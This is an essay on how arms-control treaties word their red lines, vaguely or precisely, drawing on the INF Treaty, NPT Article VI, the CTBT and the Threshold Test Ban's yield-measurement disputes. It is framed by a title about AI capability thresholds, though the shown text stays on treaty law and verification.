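# Vague and precise red lines in arms-control treaties, and what they imply for AI capability thresholds

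## What a treaty red line is and how its wording can be vague

In an arms-control treaty, states give up certain weapons or accept limits on how they build, keep or use them. A red line in such a treaty is a stated limit on conduct or capability, and a state that crosses it breaks its promise or triggers a response. Negotiators define some red lines with numbers and others with phrases such as "good faith" or "at an early date", which leave much to later judgement. The choice affects how other states can enforce the treaty and how well it works over time. People who write limits on advanced AI now face the same choice when they set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer or a state must add safeguards, stop or report.

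The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty sets a numerical red line. In the Reagan Library's text (1987), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with "a range capability equal to or in excess of 500 kilometers", up to 5,500 kilometers. Article VI of the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (the NPT, 1968) is vaguer, committing each party "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" towards ending the nuclear arms race and disarmament.

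If one of the two INF governments builds a new ground-launched ballistic missile and test-fires it to 700 kilometers, it has broken the treaty, unless a listed exception applies (research boosters, for instance). Article VII defines the range of a new ballistic missile as the greatest distance to which its owner has tested it, and Article VI bans flight tests within the forbidden range band. To establish the violation, the other side needs little more than a reliable measurement of the flight.

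Suppose that a nuclear-armed party to the NPT attends disarmament talks for ten years, makes proposals that it expects the others to refuse, and orders new warheads in the meantime. Whether it is in breach depends on what good faith requires and which measures count as effective, and lawyers disagree about both. One legal analysis, *The Meaning of Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, describes the nature and exact scope of the article's duties as uncertain. The wording does exclude some conduct, since a state that refused every invitation to talk would have trouble claiming that it was pursuing negotiations, but most real conduct is much less extreme.

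### Terms for different kinds of wording

A treaty's wording is precise to the extent that it settles in advance which acts comply. It can be imprecise in more than one way, and different kinds of imprecision need different remedies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* defines a term as vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of "vehicle". Everyone applies the word to a car, but people disagree with one another, and even with themselves, about whether it applies to an elevator. The phrase "at an early date" in Article VI of the NPT is vague in this sense. The treaty dates from 1968, so 1971 would have been early and 2071 would not, but no particular year in between marks the change. "Meaningful timeframe" is a convenient label for any time limit without a date, but the phrase does not appear in the NPT.

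Ambiguous wording has two or more distinct readings, each of which may be precise. Norman Wulf, who led the US delegation to the 2000 NPT review conference, gives an example in Arms Control Today's *Misinterpreting the NPT*. The conference called for "an appropriate body with a mandate to deal with nuclear disarmament". The Americans took this to mean an ad hoc group with no power to negotiate. Other delegations had other definitions in mind, and all of them knew this when they agreed on the phrase. Distinguishing ambiguity from vagueness is useful in treaty work, although some scholars treat vagueness as a kind of ambiguity. Parties can resolve an ambiguity by choosing one of the readings. If a term is vague, they may agree entirely on what it means and still have to decide where on a scale it stops applying.

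A gap is conduct that the text does not cover, even when the wording is clear. The INF limits apply only to "ground-launched" missiles, so no interpretation can extend them to a missile of the same range launched from a ship or an aircraft.

Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. Drafters fix the content of a rule beforehand, but leave the content of a standard for someone to judge afterwards on the facts of the case. The NPT contains both. Article III required talks on nuclear inspections to begin "within 180 days" of the treaty's entry into force, which is a rule. Article X allows a state to leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests, which is a standard.

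The remaining pair concerns what a state owes. An obligation of conduct is a duty to try in a certain way, and an obligation of result is a duty to bring about an outcome. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, drew this distinction in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025 (United Nations, 2025). An obligation of conduct can be demanding because, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary of the opinion, *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, it calls for best efforts and due diligence, and a state acts wrongfully if it fails to use all the means at its disposal. In arms control, "pursue negotiations" is on its face an obligation of conduct. The INF phrase "shall eliminate" states an obligation of result with a deadline of three years after entry into force, by which neither side was to possess any intermediate-range missiles.

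Obligations of conduct and obligations of result can each be vague or precise. The 180-day clause is an obligation of conduct, since it requires states only to start negotiating, but it leaves almost no doubt about when they must start. A promise to achieve disarmament "at an early date" would be an obligation of result with a vague deadline.

Drafters must also decide what to measure. A threshold of 500 kilometers, for example, uses range as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing feared. AI policy often uses training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into building a model) in the same way. Alternatively, a treaty can use a general purpose criterion, which defines the ban by the purpose for which a state holds an item, without listing items. The INF Treaty also has a narrow purpose test, which exempts from its limits ballistic missiles developed and tested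 solely to intercept objects above the earth's surface.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) treats precision as one of three things that make an agreement more or less like law, along with obligation and delegation. Obligation means that a commitment legally binds the states that made it, so the general rules and procedures of international law apply to their behaviour. Precision means that the rules define unambiguously what those states must, may or must not do. Delegation means that the states have authorized third parties, such as courts or international agencies, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further rules. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

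Abbott and colleagues classify a range of arrangements as high or low on each dimension. Four of them show how freely the three can combine:

| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet arms-control treaties | High | High | Low |
| Original competition rules of the European Economic Community | High | Low | High |
| 1985 Vienna convention on the ozone layer | High | Low | Low |
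| 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security | Low | High | Low |

Article VI of the NPT does not appear in their classification, but they quote it as an example of a vague treaty commitment, and it belongs with the ozone convention. It is part of a binding treaty, its terms are imprecise, and no court or agency has standing authority under the treaty to rule on whether a state has met it. The Helsinki Final Act is the opposite case. Its signatories specified that nobody could register it with the UN as a treaty, which was their way of showing that it did not bind them in law, and yet they wrote it in fairly definite terms. ("High" is a little generous here. In their prose the same scholars call the Act "moderately precise", and a two-way classification has no room for that.)

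It is easiest to see that the dimensions are independent when two kinds of document use nearly the same words. A 1968 United Nations draft resolution, with the NPT's text annexed to it, requests the nuclear-weapon states "urgently to pursue negotiations on effective measures" for ending the arms race "at an early date". The request contains most of Article VI and is just as vague, but a request in a General Assembly resolution is not a treaty duty. The treaty also gives other states the right to make a legal claim, to use legal procedures and remedies, and to insist that the accused government answer in terms of the text and its purpose instead of pleading its interests. These rights have some value even when the text is vague, though perhaps not much. Abbott and colleagues note that some treaty provisions are so general that nobody can meaningfully assess compliance. They also cite a US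 State Department manual according to which very general undertakings, with no criteria for performance, frequently reflect an intention not to be legally bound.

A vague text can constrain more than a precise one. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour changes nothing for drivers who normally travel at 50, but a rule to "drive slowly" may bring them down to 40 if that is how they understand "slowly." Drafters can also use precise wording to create exceptions and loopholes.

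Vague treaty wording does most harm where states delegate little authority to courts or other bodies to interpret it. Standards such as "due care" work well in domestic legal systems because courts apply them in case after case and build up precedent. Similarly, the treaty behind the early European competition rules banned agreements that distorted competition, and the European courts and the Commission worked out over the years what that covered. In most areas of international relations, no such court is available or states seldom use it, so the governments bound by a vague norm usually interpret it themselves. This is the central difficulty with a phrase like "good faith" in an arms-control treaty, and it results more from the lack of a court than from the wording.

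Governments know that precise wording can limit the authority they delegate. When states met in Rome in 1998 to found an international criminal court, the United States pressed for "clear, precise, and specific definitions" of each crime because it wanted to avoid giving judges broad authority. *The Concept of International Delegation* argues more generally that precision indicates a high level of legalization but may indicate a low level of delegation.

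### Enforcement without a world government

No central authority compels states to keep their treaties. When a state appears to break one, other states rely on a loose set of legal rules, institutions and self-help, and the first step is nearly always an argument about what the text means.

The rules for that argument are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Article 26 obliges parties to perform every treaty in good faith, so the duty covers both the INF Treaty's numbers and Article VI of the NPT. Under Article 31, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter also takes into account any later agreement between the parties about its meaning, and any later practice that establishes such an agreement. Article 32 lets the interpreter use the negotiating record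 and the circumstances of the treaty's conclusion to confirm a reading, or to settle one where Article 31 leaves the meaning "ambiguous or obscure" or leads to a manifestly absurd result.

The Vienna Convention covers only treaties that states concluded after it entered into force on 27 January 1980, which excludes the NPT and the Geneva Protocol of 1925. This matters less in practice because Article 4 preserves any rule that binds states independently of the Convention, and much of the Convention restates principles that states already accepted. Wulf's article is a hostile review of a book on the NPT by the law professor Daniel Joyner. Both men start from Article 31, which narrows their dispute but does not settle it, because they disagree about how to apply it. Joyner counts the disarmament steps that the 2000 review conference adopted as a later agreement between the parties, and so as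 part of the standard for judging compliance with Article VI. Wulf replies that such documents are political commitments without the force of law.

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states may stop performing a treaty if another party commits a "material breach", meaning a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not sanction or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a treaty between two states, the injured party may then terminate or suspend the treaty. In a treaty among many, the remaining parties may do so by unanimous agreement. A single state acting alone can only suspend, and only if the breach specially affects it or radically changes the position of every party. One state's secret arsenal could well change every party's position in this way. A failure to negotiate seriously is harder to treat as a material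 breach, because the accuser must show both that a breach occurred and that the provision was essential.

Treaty bodies supply some of the facts about whether states are complying. Under Article III of the NPT, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. No inspector checks compliance with Article VI, which is reviewed only at the conferences on the whole treaty, normally held every five years. The INF parties set up no international agency and instead exchanged data regularly and inspected each other.

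The UN Security Council can go further, as it did when it required Iraq to accept inspections, destroy weapons and pay compensation. But each of its five permanent members can veto such measures, and these are the same five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-armed, so a complaint about Article VI is unlikely to succeed there. Courts can give binding rulings, but an injured state can use only procedures that the other state has accepted.

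States can also respond to a violation by themselves. Abbott and colleagues list reprisals, the withdrawal of equivalent concessions, and unfriendly but lawful acts such as suspending foreign aid. International law requires the response to be proportionate and restricts the use of force. A state can also leave the treaty. Most arms-control agreements contain the withdrawal clause quoted earlier from Article X of the NPT, and each state decides for itself whether "extraordinary events" have occurred. The NPT does constrain withdrawal, but only procedurally, by requiring the state to give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council and to state its reasons.

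### Two meanings of durability

People who call a treaty durable may mean that it has stayed in force for a long time, or that its red line still covers the conduct its drafters had in mind. The INF Treaty shows the difference. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it entered into force on 1 June 1988 and led to the destruction of 2,692 missiles. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, and President Trump's stated reason was that Russia had developed and fielded a missile system that violated the treaty. On the American account, then, the line still described the forbidden weapon after 31 years, even though the treaty itself had failed.

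The NPT has lasted better in the first sense. On 11 May 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely without changing the 1968 wording of Article VI.

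## Why negotiators choose vague wording

The NPT's 180-day clause shows that its drafters could write an exact deadline when they wanted one. Vague wording such as "at an early date" is usually deliberate, and governments often have several reasons for it at once.

Most of those reasons appeared during the negotiation of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) still lists it as not in force. It bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but Goldblat (1997) noted that the negotiators had no definition of "nuclear explosion". A bomb test is plainly a nuclear explosion, but some laboratory experiments also release a small amount of nuclear energy, and the treaty does not specify when such a release becomes an explosion.

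### Disagreement among the parties

Vague wording can let governments sign a treaty even when they disagree about part of its content. Koremenos and Hong illustrate this in *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, a working paper on treaty design, with two imaginary states drafting a clause on women's rights at work. On a scale from 1 to 10, one state's own practice is at 8 and the other's is at 6. Both want to raise standards in the rest of the world, but each would rather have no treaty than change its own practice, so a precise clause at either level would lose one of them. If they write that state agencies shall enforce the right "when possible", both can sign. Under the same clause, a third state whose practice is at 3 still has to improve.

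The American Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect the right to life "in general, from the moment of conception". Twelve of the 23 member states of the Organization of American States permitted abortion in some cases, and the drafters' vague phrase "in general" allowed every government to defend the text at home.

In the CTBT talks, the five recognised nuclear powers disagreed about how large an explosion the treaty should permit. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, recounts that the United States wanted to count a yield equal to four pounds of explosive as zero. China would not accept this, and other nuclear powers wanted a much higher limit. On 10 August 1995 France stopped pushing for a threshold and endorsed the Australian wording that became Article I. The next day President Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban". The governments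 had failed to agree on a number, and leaving it out made the ban stricter than any threshold they had discussed.

Vague wording settles a disagreement only if each side can accept the other's reading. Koremenos and Hong compare two hypothetical treaties. The first treaty abolishes child labor without defining a child, and one state protects everyone under 18 while another protects only those under 15. The stricter state would like the other to do more, but it is still better off than with no treaty. The second treaty tells nuclear rivals only to "reduce ballistic weapons". The state that cut more could end up worse off than if it had never signed. Koremenos and Hong call this a coordination problem, meaning that the parties must settle on one exact outcome to gain from cooperating, and say this is why treaties such as New START, the US–Russian agreement on nuclear forces, need exact terms.

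Ambiguity can serve the same purpose as vagueness. *Agreeing to Disagree*, an article on Security Council Resolution 1441 (the 2002 resolution on Iraq's disarmament), argues that the Council's members knowingly accepted language that would support arguments on both sides. It adds that each member probably believed its own reading was legally correct. No court had jurisdiction to decide afterwards which reading was right.

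### Technology that drafters cannot foresee

Drafters also choose vague wording because they do not know what weapons engineers will build. A broad phrase may cover future weapons that a list of existing ones would omit.

This argument supports general wording better than vague wording. In *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil (2026) distinguishes generality, which is how wide a category is, from vagueness, which is how blurred its edges are. He adapts an example from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A ban on "horse-drawn carriages" written in 1885 would have missed the motor car, which appeared a year later, but a ban on "vehicles" would have covered it, because almost everyone agrees that a car is a vehicle. The word may be vague when applied to an elevator, but its breadth makes it useful when a new machine appears.

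The CTBT's drafters chose general wording over a list of prohibited environments. A 1963 treaty had banned nuclear explosions in three environments but not underground. According to the Acronym Institute, Russia wanted the new treaty to list the environments it covered. *Article I*, an American analysis of the treaty's basic obligations, explains that leaving out the list avoids confusion about possible loopholes. The ban applies everywhere, so on this point it is broad but not vague.

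States sometimes write precise agreements even when the future is uncertain. Koremenos and Hong judged that 78 percent of the economic agreements they examined, but only 27 percent of the human rights agreements, were made under high uncertainty about the consequences of cooperation. Yet the economic agreements were far more precise. The comparison with arms control is loose, because uncertainty about prices or harvests differs from uncertainty about weapons. But states can also prepare for surprises with short durations, amendment procedures and exit clauses, and they can combine any of these with exact numbers.

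### The cost of detail

Precise wording takes work because each added number or definition gives negotiators something more to dispute, first within their own government and then with the other one. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes how the United States prepared its arms-control positions. The national security staff, the State and Defense Departments, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA normally took part, and sometimes the Energy Department or NASA did too. Each had its own responsibilities and objectives, and offices within the larger departments also had a say.

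*Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) analyses the choice between a rule and a standard as a question of when to work out what the law requires. A rule typically takes more work to create, because its drafters must settle its content in advance. A standard takes less work to create, but people need more effort to interpret it when they decide how to act, and a judge needs more effort to apply it to what they did. The case for a rule is therefore stronger the more often the law will be applied.

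Suppose a rule costs 100 units to draft and 1 unit to apply in each case, while a standard costs 10 to draft and 4 to apply. After *n* cases, the rule has cost 100 + *n* and the standard 10 + 4*n*. The totals are equal at 30 cases, and after that the rule is cheaper. But if new technology makes the rule obsolete every ten cases, the parties must spend another 100 units each time to redraft it.

| Cases so far | Standard | Rule, drafted once | Rule, redrafted every ten cases |
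|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 110 | 110 |
| 30 | 130 | 130 | 330 |
| 60 | 250 | 160 | 660 |

With redrafting, the rule costs 110 per ten cases, while the standard costs 10 initially and then 40 per ten cases, so the rule never becomes cheaper. With these numbers, a rule must last at least 34 cases between redrafts to be cheaper in the long run.

This comparison fits arms control imperfectly. Any one treaty produces few serious disputes, which favors standards. But the figure of 4 per case holds only if somebody can apply the standard and settle the dispute. Where no court has jurisdiction, governments may argue for years without settling anything, and no precedent makes the next dispute easier to resolve. Negotiators also do the drafting but leave the interpretation to later officials, so a delegation that wants to finish may choose a vague phrase even when precise wording would take less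 work overall.

Vague wording can also take a lot of time and effort to negotiate. Delegations spent two and a half years and thousands of official sessions on the Helsinki Final Act, contesting every word, yet many of the sentences they accepted contain words such as "appropriate" and "necessary".

### Freedom of action

A government may want a limit that binds others without restricting its own plans. In the CTBT talks, the nuclear powers' positions closely followed their technical interests. The Acronym Institute reports that Russia, the United States, Britain and France all at first wanted the treaty to allow very small explosions. China feared that it lacked the technology for such tests, so it wanted the treaty to prohibit any weapon test "which releases nuclear energy".

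The American analysis shows how leaving "nuclear explosion" undefined benefited the United States. The US government decided at the outset that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably be "problematic". It planned to keep its weapons reliable through computer modelling, experiments with fissile material that stop short of a chain reaction, and laser fusion experiments, some of which release nuclear energy. The analysis states that none of these is a nuclear explosion and that its list of permitted activities is only illustrative. A definition would have required the other parties to agree on which activities counted, and some of them might have wanted to prohibit experiments that the United States planned to conduct.

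Powerful states have the most to gain from this freedom. If a treaty leaves a term vague, their practice can influence what the term comes to mean, and they can follow their own reading without openly breaking a rule.

Precise wording can protect a government's plans just as well as vague wording. Canfil notes that a state that privately knows of a coming technology may press for language that leaves it out of the ban, as the United States did in Cold War arms-control talks and as Russia did with the novichok nerve agents. For the other parties, this gap may be worse than vagueness, since a vague term at least gives them grounds to argue that the ban covers the new weapon.

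### Conduct just short of the line

If a treaty bans missiles with a range of 500 kilometers or more, a state can lawfully build one with a range of 499. Drafters sometimes prefer a vaguer limit because states cannot be sure how far they may safely go, so a cautious government has to leave a margin.

The negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty worried that a state could evade it by describing a militarily useful explosion as a civil engineering project. They added "or any other nuclear explosion" to the ban on weapon tests so that nobody would have to judge an explosion's purpose. The CTBT's negotiators kept the phrase over the objections of China, which wanted to leave room for peaceful underground explosions. China accepted the ban after they agreed that a later review conference could consider permitting such explosions, though any change would need consensus.

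The drafters prevented that evasion by using a category so broad that the purpose did not matter. A vague term offers less protection, because it deters only governments that fear an unfavorable reading. A bolder government can act in the uncertain area and claim that it has complied. Studies of enforcement have directly tested whether vague limits make states more cautious.

### Inspections that no one will accept

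A precise limit is of little use to the other parties unless they can check whether a state has kept to it. To check a four-pound cap on nuclear yield, for instance, they would probably need instruments close to the experiment, inside some of a nuclear power's most secret sites. Governments that refuse such access have a reason to avoid a numerical limit.

Preparations for a nuclear test are hard both to define and to inspect. Germany and Sweden wanted the CTBT to ban them along with the test itself. According to the American analysis, negotiators rejected the idea as unnecessary, too difficult to define, and too complicated and costly to verify. A country may dig a shaft to prepare for a test or for an innocent purpose, so an enforceable ban would have needed a detailed definition and many intrusive visits. The United States also opposed the ban because it wanted to keep its ability to resume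 testing if it ever withdrew from the treaty.

The negotiators could have banned preparations in vague terms, without providing for inspections, but they left preparations out of the treaty. A state that prepares a test therefore does not breach the treaty, though worried parties may use the treaty's consultation procedure and any state may go to the Security Council.

### How often treaties are vague

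These cases explain why particular texts are vague, but not how common vagueness is. The best-known evidence on that comes from the Continent of International Law project, led by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, which examined a random sample of agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series. Koremenos (2016) reports in *(Im)precision and reservations* that 2 percent of the economic agreements use very or somewhat vague language, compared with almost 40 percent of the human rights agreements.

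The working paper by Koremenos and Hong describes how coders rated the main provisions of all 234 agreements in the sample on a four-point scale, based on how easily an observer could tell whether a party was complying. Export quotas in the 1962 coffee agreement counted as very precise. The Antarctic Treaty's ban on "measures of a military nature" counted as somewhat precise because the treaty gives examples but no complete list. In the African human rights charter, the right to express opinions counted as somewhat vague, and a general right to "civil and political rights" as very vague.

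| Field | Agreements | Very vague (%) | Somewhat vague (%) | Somewhat precise (%) | Very precise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 0 | 2 | 62 | 36 |
| Environment | 43 | 2 | 28 | 49 | 21 |
| Human rights | 41 | 7 | 32 | 46 | 15 |
| Security | 47 | 2 | 17 | 45 | 36 |

By this count, about nine of the security agreements (19 percent) are vague. The security category covers more than arms control, including pacts such as the 1947 Inter-American defense pact, so the figure is only a rough guide to disarmament treaties.

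Two people coded each agreement independently, and a third reviewed the precision scores across the whole sample. The reviewer changed the scores of 15 percent of the agreements, all but one by a single step. The scores are therefore fairly consistent, but they depend on judgement.

Koremenos and Hong then tested why the fields differ. They compared agreements where states had to coordinate on one exact outcome with agreements where states merely disagreed about the best outcome. The need to coordinate raised the odds of a more precise text about sixfold, which fits the contrast between New START and a child labor treaty. The number of parties had no statistically significant effect, although larger groups might seem to need vague compromises more often.

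They also conclude that human rights agreements are no longer distinctive once the analysis accounts for these problems and for the number of parties. The evidence for this is weaker. Before the adjustment, the odds of a more precise score were about a quarter as high for human rights agreements as for security agreements. Afterwards, they were a little over half as high. The remaining difference is not statistically significant, but with only 41 human rights agreements, the estimate is too uncertain to show that the difference has disappeared.

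### Counting vague words

A dictionary-based measure of imprecision uses a computer instead of human coders. It is based on a search of 473 articles about how law-like international agreements are, which turned up seven words that scholars treat as signs of imprecision: "appropriate", "reasonable", "critical", "necessary", "essential", "substantial" and "adequate". Synonyms from a thesaurus brought the list to 54 words. A treaty's imprecision score is the share of its sentences that contain at least one of them.

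The designers applied the measure to the founding treaties of 76 international organizations, almost 20,000 sentences in all, excluding preambles, annexes and protocols. The average score was 9.3 percent. The founding declaration of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) scored zero. The Helsinki Final Act, which created the forerunner of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, scored highest, at 23.4 percent.

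Treaties were vaguer when exactly one major power was among the founding members, which supports the idea that strong states like to keep room for their own interpretations. They were also vaguer when the founders delegated more authority to the organization's permanent staff, who can use open wording to deal with matters the founders did not anticipate. The number of founding states again made no clear difference. These are correlations, and some are fragile. The major-power result disappeared when the designers measured how concentrated power was among the members, and the delegation result narrowly lost statistical significance when they counted words instead of sentences.

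Counting words gives reproducible results but misses much of what matters in a treaty. Article VI of the NPT contains none of the seven core words, and the designers left "good faith" off the list because they wanted only words that states habitually use to widen the room for interpretation. The method also gives every sentence equal weight, so a loose phrase about office procedure counts as much as one in the central obligation. ASEAN's perfect score comes from a short declaration that commits its members to little. The Helsinki Final Act has the worst score, although Abbott and colleagues, reading it as a whole, classed it as precise. Word counts may detect a drafting habit across many documents, but they are a poor way to judge a single red line.

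### Compromise or empty promise

Vague wording may be an honest way to manage a disagreement or a sign that the parties do not mean to comply. The title of Klabbers's lecture course on treaty law, *Disagreement Reduced to Writing* (2025), sums up the first view. Chayes and Chayes likewise regard a treaty as an accommodation of interests, which governments partly discover while they negotiate. They assume that states tend to keep their commitments, but admit that nobody can prove with statistics either this or the opposite claim, that states comply only when it suits them.

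It is reasonable to be suspicious of vague wording, because a government that expects to break its promise has a reason to keep the promise vague. Precise terms narrow the range of reasonable interpretations, which makes a violation harder to deny. The State Department manual on general undertakings, which Abbott and colleagues cite, also supports this suspicion.

Koremenos argues that vague language is often a rational choice by states that want to cooperate, and she rejects the suspicious view as a general explanation. Her work with Hong offers a way to test her argument. If states use vague wording to bridge a real disagreement, then as the disagreement shrinks, later agreements on the same subject should become more precise and states should withdraw their reservations, which exempt them from parts of a treaty. States that wanted only an excuse for violations would have little reason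 to do either.

They find some support for both predictions. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights does not explicitly ban the death penalty. A covenant 18 years later restricted it, and protocols in the 1980s banned it with limited exceptions for wartime. In the random sample, 13 human rights agreements had reservations from the time of signature, and states later withdrew some of the reservations to more than half of these agreements. By Koremenos and Hong's count, 25 states had withdrawn reservations to the convention on discrimination against women, but states had withdrawn only one of 37 reservations to the convention on racial discrimination. Some objections to the racial discrimination convention rest on constitutional protections of free speech.

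This evidence shows that vague promises can be sincere, but not how often they are. Koremenos and Hong describe part of it as anecdotal and accept that some governments ratify insincerely. Their main explanation also depends on problems that researchers inferred from the agreements, with help from background research. Researchers who see exact quotas in an agreement may infer that it needed them, whatever its drafters thought. The project used separate teams to reduce this risk, but Koremenos helped both to code the problems and to settle disagreements about the treaties' design.

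Vague wording is less reassuring in arms-control treaties than in human rights treaties. Governments that seriously intend to limit their rivals' weapons have a strong reason to want exact terms, because the side that disarms further may regret signing. When they accept a vague limit instead, they may have failed to agree on a number, refused inspections, or decided to keep the weapons, and an outsider cannot tell which from the wording alone. Their response to later proposals for a date, a number or an inspection is better evidence of what they intended.

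## What precise limits gain and how they fail

Governments that accept a number can build inspections around it. Under the INF Treaty, whose text the Reagan Library publishes, each side listed the location of every missile it had to destroy and updated the list every six months. Until it destroyed a missile, it had to keep it at a listed site or in transit between sites, for no more than 25 days per journey. An inspector who found a missile anywhere else had found a violation, regardless of why it was there. The treaty also counted a cruise missile's airframe as a complete missile, and if one missile of a type fell within the range band, it treated all missiles of that type as falling within it. The two countries had finished destroying the missiles covered by the treaty by 1991, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017).

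*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed how well verification systems detected cheating. The strongest systems for US–Russian treaties, used for the INF Treaty, START and New START, had no known major failures and caught the few known attempts at serious violation. Such a review can count only failures that were later discovered, but weaker systems did worse by the same measure. An earlier NPT inspection system, which focused on the nuclear sites that governments declared, repeatedly missed secret ones.

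A precise rule also makes a violation harder to explain away. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 required the United States and the Soviet Union to place new early-warning radars on the edge of their territory, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, deep inside the country and facing across it. The Soviet government called it a space-tracking station for several years, then admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

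### Disputed measurement

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from conducting underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy of an explosion, expressed as a weight of TNT, and 150 kilotons is roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, trace the figure to bargaining inside the American government. The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Secretary of State Kissinger then raised the offer to 150, because he had learned overnight that the secretary of defense would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of these limits. The treaty did not take effect until 1976, and in the meantime the American laboratories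 tested new warheads at two to seven times the coming limit. The number was exact, but its authors had chosen it so that it would interfere little with their plans.

To check the limit, each side measured the seismic waves from the other's tests and converted their strength into a yield. The American formula had the form

M = A + B log *q* + *c*

where M is the seismic magnitude, *q* is the yield in kilotons, A and B are constants from past tests, and *c* corrects for the geology of the test site. The United States had worked out the constants from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of a seismic wave, while the colder rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it strongly, so the same bomb looks larger there. American scientists already knew how large the error could be. In 1965 they had exploded an 80-kiloton device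 on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons.

When the two countries began observing the limit in 1976, US Air Force analysts reported several Soviet tests well above it. Their scientific panel conceded the next year that the estimates needed a geological correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any Soviet test. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

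Even with the right correction, any single estimate could be wrong by chance. American officials described their method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of estimates for a true yield of 150 kilotons would fall between 75 and 300. Defense officials therefore told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a cheating government cannot choose whether the error makes its test look smaller or larger. The odds below assume the same error curve, no remaining geological bias, and independent errors in different tests.

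| True yield (kilotons) | Chance that one test measures 150 or less | Chance that three tests all do |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 200 | 21% | 0.9% |
| 250 | 7% | 0.04% |
| 300 | 2.5% | 0.002% |

The treaty allowed tests of up to 150 kilotons. A series of 300-kiloton tests would almost certainly have been exposed as a violation, but tests at exactly 150 kilotons would also have appeared to break the limit half the time. By 1988, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had yield estimates that could lie above the limit, as did about the same number of American tests when analyzed with the same methods.

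The negotiators had foreseen some of this. They agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year because a weapon with a predicted yield of 145 kilotons might turn out to be more powerful, as the Nuclear Museum explains. They also planned to exchange the true yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area, which would have corrected most of the bias. But the exchange was due only after ratification, which the US Senate delayed partly because some senators doubted the measurements. Each side received the other's data in June 1988, more than twelve years after the limit took effect.

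President Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and they calculate the yield from how fast it is crushed. Reagan's administration claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. When the two governments tried it together on an American test in Nevada in 1988, CORRTEX measured about 155 to 163 kilotons, according to press reports, while the Soviet seismic estimate was 140. The American ambassador to the talks said the true yield was clearly below the limit.

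Negotiations on verification began in November 1987 and produced new protocols in June 1990. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The new rules let each side use the cable method at the other's site for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test on 24 October, before the treaty entered into force.

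van der Vink and Paine blame the delay mainly on politics. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted the same factor of two, reasoning that they would notice a series of large tests and that a single one would bring the Soviets little advantage. The Reagan and Bush administrations opposed any further limits on testing, and the argument about measurement helped to postpone them. Both writers worked for organizations that had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union, so they had a stake in the method they defend. A 1988 study for Congress nevertheless agreed with them that CORRTEX would be no great improvement on well-calibrated seismic measurement. The treaty's drafters had agreed on 150 kilotons without agreeing on how to treat a reading of 160, and this gave officials who disliked the treaty an argument against ratifying it.

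### Disputed facts under a clear rule

The INF Treaty's parties both accepted the limit of 500 kilometers but argued about whether one missile violated it. The test-flight rule described earlier applies only to ballistic missiles. The treaty defines a new cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel. A government can therefore break the treaty with a cruise missile it has tested only over short distances. Its rival has to establish how far the missile could fly, which may require knowing about the missile's fuel and engine or having a record of a longer flight.

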